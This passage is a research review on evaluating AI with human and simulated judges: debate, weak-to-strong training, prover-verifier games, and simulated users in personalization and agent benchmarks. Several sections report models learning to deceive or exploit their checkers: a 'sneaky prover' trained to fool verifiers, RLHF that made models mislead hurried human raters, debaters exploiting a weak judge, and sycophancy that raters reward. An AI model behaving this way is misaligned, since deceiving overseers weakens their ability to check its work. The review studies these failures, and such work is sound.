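Human judges lose concentration. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates their judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could expose a lie. Better rules, such as requiring at least two rounds, could prevent some of these mistakes. People also improve with practice. Crowdworkers in Parrish and colleagues' study gained about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten.

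Boredom doesn't affect a model judge, but its skill is fixed unless somebody retrains it or changes its prompt. Longer debates can even make it less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after the second round. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points.

The people in these studies were also better-than-average judges, because researchers had usually selected them. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions. A company that hired judges without a similar test might get results closer to those from model judges.

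Verified quotations probably account for much of the success with hidden stories. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When the researchers removed quotations from debates judged by models, accuracy fell, because a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Carro and colleagues' judges had no verified quotations, which may be one reason people gained less in that study.

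People were better than models at recognizing when they might be wrong. Khan and colleagues' human judges tended to be underconfident after debates, while the model judges were overconfident. A developer could keep only the human judgments made with at least 75% confidence. In debates where the judge could not ask questions, this would keep 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were correct.

Pooling several judges also works better with people than with models. If three judges each err independently on 12% of debates, the majority is wrong on only 4% of them. Khan and colleagues' human judges came close to this, as combining up to six judgments raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A majority of three votes from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by only four points, and further votes didn't help, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Independent errors would have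 produced a gain of about ten points. The human result may overstate the benefit of pooling judges, however, because some of the gain could come from averaging over differences in the debaters' performance instead of mistakes by the judges.

Carro and colleagues found that voting weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but raised the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs only from 52.5% to 55.3%. Seven copies were not significantly better than three. When the copies had to discuss a question and reach a consensus, they became less accurate, because judges in the minority gave way whether or not they were right.

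Model judges may also share blind spots with the debaters, just as gold reward models can share errors with proxies. Studies so far mostly compare how often each kind of judge is right, so we can't tell from them how common shared blind spots are. These blind spots matter more when developers train the debaters. Carro and colleagues' review mentions a 2026 study in which training against a weaker model judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. That judge's scores can't be used to determine whether the same tricks would work on people.

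### Small models in place of human checkers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of a person, without any debate, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which asked whether a capable model can learn from a supervisor who is often wrong. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then trained a larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy of the larger model trained on correct ones. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the copy's accuracy that the larger model closes. If the small model scores 60%, the larger model 75% and the copy 80%, the larger model has recovered 75% of the gap.

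The students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training objective included an extra term favoring GPT-4's own confident predictions. Results were much worse on reward modeling, the task most like learning from human preferences, where students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

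A student model can outperform its supervisor if it is already fairly good at finding the right answers and the supervisor's mistakes look like noise. If the mistakes form a pattern that the student can learn, it may reproduce them. The experiment's results therefore apply to human supervisors only if people's mistakes are about as hard to imitate as a small model's.

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and the real problem. The first is that advanced models may find human errors especially easy to imitate, because they train on enormous amounts of human writing. The second is that people have written about all the tasks in the experiment, and the large model had probably seen much of that writing. Abilities that no person has could be harder to bring out, because the training text contains no examples of them. Both differences could make the results too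 optimistic. Replacing the small model with human labelers would only test whether human errors are easier to imitate.

Prover-verifier games use a small model for a different purpose, which is to make a large model's work easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the method to grade-school mathematics problems. The training repeats the following steps:

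1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a large model, the helpful prover, to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train another large model, the sneaky prover, to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier that the next round of training can correct. A helpful prover facing a well-trained verifier has to write solutions that even a much weaker reader can recognize as correct.

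Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether this worked for people with little time to check each solution. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training against a small model therefore had the intended effect on people, but it also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving them. In contrast, training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to follow.

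The evidence is limited to problems with known answers, because the method needs those answers to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hope later work can manage with few or no such answers. The helpful prover also gives up some accuracy for clarity, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper defines checkability in terms of the verifier, so it would take a separate test to show that people find the translations easier to check.

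### Feedback training that misled human checkers

Ordinary feedback training can have the opposite effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs. They did not intend any part of the training to encourage deception. They asked people to judge 250 answers or programs from before the training and 250 from after it, without saying which were which. People had three minutes for each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes for each program.

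People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. They also made more mistakes in judging it. On questions about stories, they approved 41% of the wrong answers models gave before training and 65% of those given after it. When the reward model was based on Chatbot Arena votes instead of judgments on the same kind of question, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of incorrect programs that people approved rose by 18 points.

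The time limit contributed to these error rates. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes, though many real labelers also work quickly. People with more time would probably have approved fewer wrong answers both before and after training. But the limit was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the increase by itself.

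In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a simulated annotator. They had seen that people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with individual people's judgments, close to the correlation between one person's judgments and another's (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and people's judgments (0.49).

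The simulation's labels agreed very closely with those of hurried human checkers. It also correctly predicted the effect of training, since programs that satisfied the simple tests won more approval from people too. The simulation was useful for finding out what would go wrong, but its labels were a bad basis for training a model to write correct programs. Copying the human checkers more closely would not have solved that problem, because their own checks were too weak.

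Kirchner and colleagues also trained against an automatic checker, but their helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge. This is most likely because they kept retraining the verifier on deceptive solutions, using the known answers, while Wen and colleagues' reward stayed the same throughout training. The two studies also differed in their tasks, models and time limits. Running both kinds of training on the same problems, with the same people checking the results, would show whether retraining the checker is enough to prevent the harm.

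## Personalised chat models judged by people and by their simulated doubles

Most simulated annotators stand in for a typical person, but testing personalization requires ones that stand in for particular people. Researchers usually create these by persona prompting, which means describing someone to a language model and asking it to judge as that person would. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare personalized chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots much as people did, but they predicted individual preferences poorly, and their conversations were very different from those of the real people.

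### Four chatbots and 530 returning participants

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. They also gave demographic details, described their values and wrote short instructions for how an AI should behave. About two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, came back to compare four chatbots:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B with only Meta's own training.
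- The pooled model was the same Llama, fine-tuned with DPO on all the PRISM participants' ratings.
- The personalized model also learned from those ratings, but had a separate learned code for each participant.
- The prompted model was an 8B or 70B Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions contained only demographics, and others added a summary of the person's preferences written by GPT-4o.

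DPO gives an answer, y, the score β log [π(y) / π₀(y)], where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. It then adjusts π until the Bradley-Terry formula fits the recorded choices. The personalized version minimizes

α × (DPO loss with the person's own code) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic code),

where α is between 0 and 1. The second term teaches the model what people generally like. Each person's code takes up the space of ten tokens before the prompt. It is a weighted mix of components that all users share, so a person's own ratings mainly have to determine the weights.

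Participants had four sessions: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each session they typed an opening message, saw all four chatbots' answers under anonymous labels and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

### What people preferred

| Chatbot | Favorite first answer | Rating compared with base (0–100 scale) | Length of first answer (characters) |
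|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Base | 22.0% | n/a | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the base model, and the base model to the prompted one. The order was the same after the full conversations. Tailoring the model to the individual added little. The personalized model's average rating was 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's, a statistically significant difference, but people did not rank the personalized model first significantly more often than the pooled one.

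Length accounts for much of this pattern. Every extra 100 characters in a first answer raised the odds that someone would choose it by 57%. After adjusting for length, people were about as likely to choose the prompted model's first answer as the base model's. The pooled model's advantage disappeared, while the personalized model kept a small one. In the ratings, all three models' differences from the base model shrank but remained significant.

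The poor result for prompting may not apply to leading commercial chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimize the prompts. People also rated the prompted 70B model six points lower than the prompted 8B one, which suggests a problem with this setup rather than with giving a chatbot information about its user.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the original PRISM ratings and also found that tailoring to the individual added little. A simple model of average preferences ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding information about the individual raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of average preferences raised it by 1.11. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55.

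Chen and colleagues did find stable differences in participants' tastes, especially in how much they rewarded length. But a typical participant held only six conversations, too few to measure one person's taste. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated tastes separately from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only about 0.02. Individual tailoring might help much more with hundreds of conversations per person.

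### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and written instructions, and tested it in two ways. In the transcript test, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations from a session and ranked the chatbots. In the live test, it received the session's instructions, such as to discuss something controversial, but no transcripts. It then held its own conversations with all four chatbots and ranked them. The live test is closer to how developers use simulated users, because in practice developers have no human transcripts to show the model.

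The written instructions were two years old, but this probably did little harm. When the participants saw them again, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences.

To compare overall rankings, the researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings of several items. It gives each chatbot a score equal to its estimated chance of being ranked first. To compare individual rankings, they used Kendall's τ. Four chatbots form six pairs, and τ for one session is

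τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If GPT-4o and a participant agree on four pairs and disagree on two, τ is 0.33. The researchers also compared each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings in the same session, to measure how consistent people are.

| Comparison | Correlation of overall scores | Average Kendall's τ | Same top choice |
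|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the person, transcript test | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o and the person, live test | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's ratings and ranking | n/a | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | n/a | 0 | 25% |

### How the overall ranking can be right when individual predictions are wrong

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. A simulator predicts A for 60 people chosen at random and B for the other 40. It matches the overall split exactly, but on average it predicts only 52 people's preferences correctly (36 of the 60 who prefer A and 16 of the 40 who prefer B). Predicting A for everyone would be correct for 60 people.

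According to the Plackett-Luce model of the human rankings, the more popular chatbot in each pair ranks higher between 51% and 65% of the time, and 59% of the time on average over the six pairs. A program that gave every participant the same ranking, from most to least popular, would therefore have an average τ of about 0.18, and it would name the right favorite about 31% of the time. GPT-4o did only slightly better than this program in the transcript test. In the live test, it had a lower τ than the program and was about as good at naming the favorite. The personal descriptions therefore seem to have contributed very little.

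This benchmark has an advantage because it uses the overall human ranking, which GPT-4o had to infer. The live test also includes disagreements that aren't errors by GPT-4o, since a chatbot may have done better in one conversation than in another. But different subjects don't explain the poor result, because τ was still about 0.1 when GPT-4o started with the participant's own opening message.

The human benchmark may be too demanding, because people gave their ratings and rankings only minutes apart and about the same conversations. In the small study described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. A τ of 0.22 corresponds to agreement on 61% of pairs, and a τ of 0.11 to about 56%.

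The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are also less impressive than they look, because they are based on only four chatbots. The human scores were 0.31 for the personalised model, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the base model and 0.17 for the prompted one. Swapping the first two scores would still give a correlation of about 0.99 with the original list. GPT-4o put those two models in the wrong order in the transcript test, but the human preference between them was too slight to make this a serious error.

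Studies of "digital twins", language models that answer surveys as particular people, have found similar gaps. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), most of the psychological effects it examined contained very little information about individuals, even when the average effect looked plausible. The twins predicted individual differences best on a task called Proportion Dominance, but the average effect there went in the wrong direction.

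### Shared and unshared biases

GPT-4o and the participants favored longer answers by similar amounts. This could explain much of GPT-4o's success in matching the participants' overall ranking. The fine-tuned models wrote the longest answers and the prompted model wrote the shortest, so a program that preferred longer answers might have ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order. Kirk and colleagues didn't test such a program, but it would be a useful control for any study that reports a match between simulated and human rankings.

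The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.4, score the chatbots for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. People were more likely to rank a sycophantic chatbot first, even after adjusting for length. Kirk and colleagues describe this bias as equal in people and simulated users, but their detailed results show a slightly stronger preference for sycophancy in the live test. People also liked chatbots that behaved like a friend, but the simulated users in the live test did not.

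Position had a much greater effect on GPT-4o than on people. The researchers randomized the order of the chatbots, so each position should have come first in 25% of sessions:

| Position | People | Transcript test | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-4o showed this bias despite instructions not to let the order influence its ranking. As in AlpacaFarm, randomizing the order turned the bias into noise. With a fixed order, it could have decided the winner.

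### Different conversations

The simulated users in the live test often chose familiar policy debates, such as remote work, work-life balance and universal basic income. Subjects that came up only with real people included abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration and events after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk. A test with these simulated users therefore provides little evidence of how a chatbot handles breaking news or the most divisive political questions.

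Simulated users also resembled each other far more than real ones did. The researchers converted each user's messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then measured the distances between users. In every type of session, the distances were so much smaller for simulated users that the two distributions barely overlapped. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most. This is worrying because a chatbot's mistakes about mental health could do serious harm, and problems that affect only some kinds of user may never appear in a simulation.

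GPT-5.4 also scored the users' own messages from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Sharing personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Repeating details of their own profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o wrote polished messages, although its prompt asked for short, casual ones. Kirk and colleagues checked the scores by having GPT-5.4 repeat some of the scoring, which tests its consistency but not whether people would agree. It was only moderately consistent on the naturalness of simulated messages, but the gap in naturalness is so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

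The chatbots also behaved differently with simulated users, giving more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated answers than they gave people. So even a perfect judge of the simulated conversations would have been judging behavior different from what real users see.

In longer conversations with the two fine-tuned models, Kirk and colleagues examined how sycophancy on one side affected the other. With people, each extra point of sycophancy in a user's message predicted 0.15 points more in the chatbot's reply, and each extra point in the chatbot's reply predicted 0.06 points more in the user's next message. With simulated users, the second effect was the same, but each extra point in the user's message predicted 0.08 points less in the chatbot's reply. These effects are small and don't prove causation, but a developer who used this simulation to check whether users and chatbots encourage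 each other's sycophancy would get the wrong answer.

### What personas leave out

GPT-4o's poor individual predictions may be due as much to the personas as to the model. Personas usually consist of demographics and people's descriptions of themselves, and Chen and colleagues found both almost useless for predicting which answers someone would choose. People's stated priorities did partly match their ratings. Those who cared most about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that other people considered creative. But people's priorities among such broad qualities didn't predict much about how they would reward length. Written comments asking for shorter or longer answers predicted that better.

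*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) supports this explanation. It found low and inconsistent agreement between persona-prompted judges and the real people, and noted that typical personas are too simple to predict much. Other people predicted the same choices about as well as the models did. Letting the model state its confidence helped, and it was right more than 80% of the time on simple two-way choices where it reported high confidence.

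Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily make its predictions more accurate. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins with rich information about a person predicted that person's answers with an average accuracy of 74.8%. Twins with only demographics scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The detailed twins reproduced differences between people somewhat better, but their answers still varied less than real people's.

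### Personalization methods tested only on simulated users

Kirk and colleagues note that academic researchers often evaluate personalization methods with simulated users instead of real ones. Their results give some support to using such tests for coarse comparisons, since a developer who relied on GPT-4o would have correctly concluded that fine-tuning was better than this kind of prompting. But the transcript test and the live test gave different results on whether individual tailoring was better than pooled training, the question that matters most for personalization.

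Simulated tests can also be circular. If researchers use the same persona to personalise a chatbot and to simulate its user, a high score mainly shows that the chatbot followed the persona. It doesn't show that the real person would be satisfied.

Human checks can have the same weakness. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its model judge agreed with a majority of human annotators on 90% of comparisons. The annotators were computer science graduate students who read the same user profiles as the model and chose the answer that better suited each profile. High agreement shows that the model interprets profiles much as other readers do, but the users described in the profiles did not judge the answers. *PersonaEval* (2026), which uses simulated users to test apps, had people check whether each simulated user behaved consistently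 with its persona. This check doesn't show whether a real person with the same background would have behaved that way.

Some methods do work with real people. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) proposes UserAlign, which learns what someone wants by asking them to compare a few answers. UserAlign beat a baseline method with simulated users and with two groups of human participants, one playing assigned personas and the other following their own preferences. Both methods did better with the people playing personas, so personas seem to make personalization look easier than it is, even when real people play them.

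PRISM-X doesn't fully isolate the value of individual tailoring, because the personalized and pooled models differed in training as well as in the use of personal codes. A more direct test would have participants compare the model using their own code with the same model using a stranger's. If they had no preference, the code would not be capturing anything personal.

### Trained simulators and past choices

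Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested a common but fairly basic technique, persona prompting with GPT-4o, and that more advanced simulators might do better. For researchers who use simulated users anyway, they recommend randomizing the order of the chatbots, starting some conversations from current news, and adjusting the simulated users to write more like people.

Newer simulators may have improved on the last point. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains models to imitate users and compares their behavior with that of 128 people in the original PRISM conversations. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator scored 80.1 out of 100 for similarity to human behavior, compared with 70.7 for the best simulator previously released by others. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent general-purpose model, scored 79.7. These scores measure how users write and react, so a simulator could score well without being able to predict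 which chatbot someone would prefer.

A different approach is to show the model a person's past choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers showed a language model up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments and had it predict new ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model judge given no information about the annotator. The spoken explanations helped most, while records of what the annotators had clicked on and read often made the predictions worse. Annotators who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the majority were harder to predict.

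This method still needs real people to make judgments and explain them. It could reduce the number of judgments each person has to make, but He and colleagues tested it on fixed pairs of answers, a setup closer to the transcript test than to the harder live one. Kirk and colleagues have released their human and simulated data together, so other researchers can test whether past choices or specially trained simulators would have predicted the participants' preferences better than GPT-4o's personas did.

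## Simulated users in agent tests and in training for user approval

The simulated users in PRISM-X only had to chat and pick a favorite. Developers also use simulated users to test AI agents, which look things up and make changes for customers, and to train assistants to please the people they talk to. When real people replaced the simulated customers, agents usually succeeded less often, and the people behaved quite differently from the simulations. Some assistants trained with simulated users also did better with real people, but others did not. The most worrying result is that training for approval can teach a model to manipulate vulnerable users, but no study has tested this directly with real people.

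### How a simulated customer tests an agent

The two main human checks used τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each test has four steps:

1. A language model playing the customer receives a written goal that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear the price of every option and choose the most expensive.
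2. The customer writes a message. The agent replies, or uses software tools to look up and change records in the company's database. It also has to follow the company's policies.
3. They take turns until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct outcome, and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The agent passes only if both are right.

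The simulated customer can change an agent's result even though it doesn't score the agent. If it leaves out half of the request or accepts the wrong item, the agent fails. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

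### Success rates with real people

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, then picked three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design.

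The same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. That looks like a close match, but an average can hide errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues measured these with a calibration error,

ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. As a made-up example, suppose that half of the conversations are about easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 80% with people. The other half are about hard tasks, where the rates are 10% and 20%. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

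The figure for the American participants was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so a few of these tasks may have failed every run by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the error at the 60% level. The average shop task had a simulated success rate of 68%, so a task that scored 60% was more likely to have scored below its true rate than above it, and people should have done slightly better than 60%. However, each level had only three tasks.

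The simulation was a better guide to some groups than to others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all those of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.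 A benchmark with one generic simulated customer would not have shown the gap between the American groups.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with humans, and blamed the human customer alone for 62.2% of those failures. They attribute this to the ambiguity and misunderstandings that real people bring to a conversation. But the participants were following instructions rather than shopping for themselves, so they could fail a task by overlooking part of the instructions. Real customers are less likely to forget what they want. The human success rates may therefore underestimate how well the agent would do with actual customers.

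### Comparing people with people

Even two groups of people won't produce identical results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results differ in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had three separate groups, 451 people in all, work through all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behavior: style, how the user shares information, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, and how the user reacts to problems. The fifth is based on calibration error and the sixth on survey ratings. For each behavior, the similarity between a simulator's rate, m, and the human rate, h, is

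100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h).

GPT-4o, for example, used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity score of about 48.

The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 47 and 67. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

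One group of people differed from another by 8.1 points on average, so a simulator can't reasonably be expected to have a calibration error of zero. GPT-4o's error in this study was 9.6 points, close to the human figure, while GPT-5.1's was 17.2. The human figure is partly noise, because each group did each task only once.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest, and lower with the four specialized simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

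The true gap in behavior could be larger than these figures. Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 passed. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject messier conversations, the screening made people look more like simulators.

Simulated users were also unreliable at rating the agent. GPT-5.1 and the participants filled in the same survey about the same conversations. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's average answer was 1.11 points higher, more than half the scale's range. It also rated its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but it was slightly less likely than people to report that the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on simulated surveys would overestimate how much customers liked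 dealing with the agent.

People also often disagreed with the automatic success check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. That is probably true, since the check accepts only one outcome and some of the tasks have known faults. But participants couldn't compare the final database with the right answer, so some of the conversations they considered successful may contain agent errors they didn't notice.

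### Too polite, too patient and too much alike

Both τ-bench studies found that simulated customers cooperate too readily. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite expressions, compared with 19.9% of human users' messages. Simulated customers also make the agent's job easier by volunteering information. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a person returning an air purifier typed a few words at a time and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline reservation. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested that the agent add bags to that reservation in the meantime.

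Simulated users are also too patient. People were more likely than simulators to use accusatory language when things went wrong, while GPT-4o proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These studies can't show how often a frustrated customer would leave, because the participants had agreed to complete the tasks. In ordinary chatbot conversations, users do leave, and they change the subject in 6% to 10% of their replies, according to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026). The simulators in that study never changed the subject, possibly because of their instructions.

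Simulated users write in too uniform a style. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. PRISM-X found that simulated users' topics also lacked variety.

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulator's behavior by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

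Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator only to be less polite. This reduced the calibration error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city improved its match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened its match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

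### Knowledge that a real user would lack

A simulated user may also have more knowledge than the person it stands for. Huang tested this with 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. The users were real people with their own goals, rather than participants playing a part. In each conversation, the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang had language models write the user's next message, then had another model judge whether the real and simulated messages pushed back against the assistant.

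Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right:

| Assistant's message | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
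| Endorsed the user's view, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, which was supposed to play that user, explained why it was wrong.

This matters for tests of sycophancy, in which a simulated user disagrees with an assistant to see whether it gives in. The important case is when the assistant is right, but Luna applies most of its pressure when the assistant is wrong.

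Other simulators behaved more like people. In a smaller test of 200 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it reacted to disagreement, but in both cases it pushed back at least twice as often as real users. Simulated users can evidently be too argumentative as well as too agreeable, depending on the model and the task.

The size of Luna's error is uncertain. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request. If all of these count as pushback, the gap between Luna's and real users' responses to challenges disappears. A model that read 40 of these messages classed about half as disguised insistence, and counting only that share would shrink the gap but not close it. No people labeled the messages, and the model that judged correctness came from the same family as Luna, so the "incorrect"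 labels partly reflect what GPT models consider incorrect.

Huang also tried telling Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown. Pushback against incorrect endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but pushback against incorrect challenges hardly changed. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it respond more to disagreement.

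### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

*Rel-A.I.* showed 50 people the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and asked whether they would rely on the rest or look the answer up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tried to reproduce the results with language models. It used the same 90 questions and compared the models with 15 published rates of human reliance, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of confidence.

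Mistral Small, one of the more accurate simulators, differed from the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It relied on confident answers far less often than people did. In mathematics, people relied on them 90.1% of the time and Mistral Small 43.2%. Averaged over the five subjects, people relied on confident answers 77 points more often than on hesitant ones, while the difference for Mistral Small was only 32 points. It still matched the direction of the human effect, relying most on confident answers and least on hesitant ones in every subject.

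Differences between subjects were harder to predict. Mistral Small's error on these was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject made no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points. They treat every choice as independent because the original study did not release individual participants' answers.

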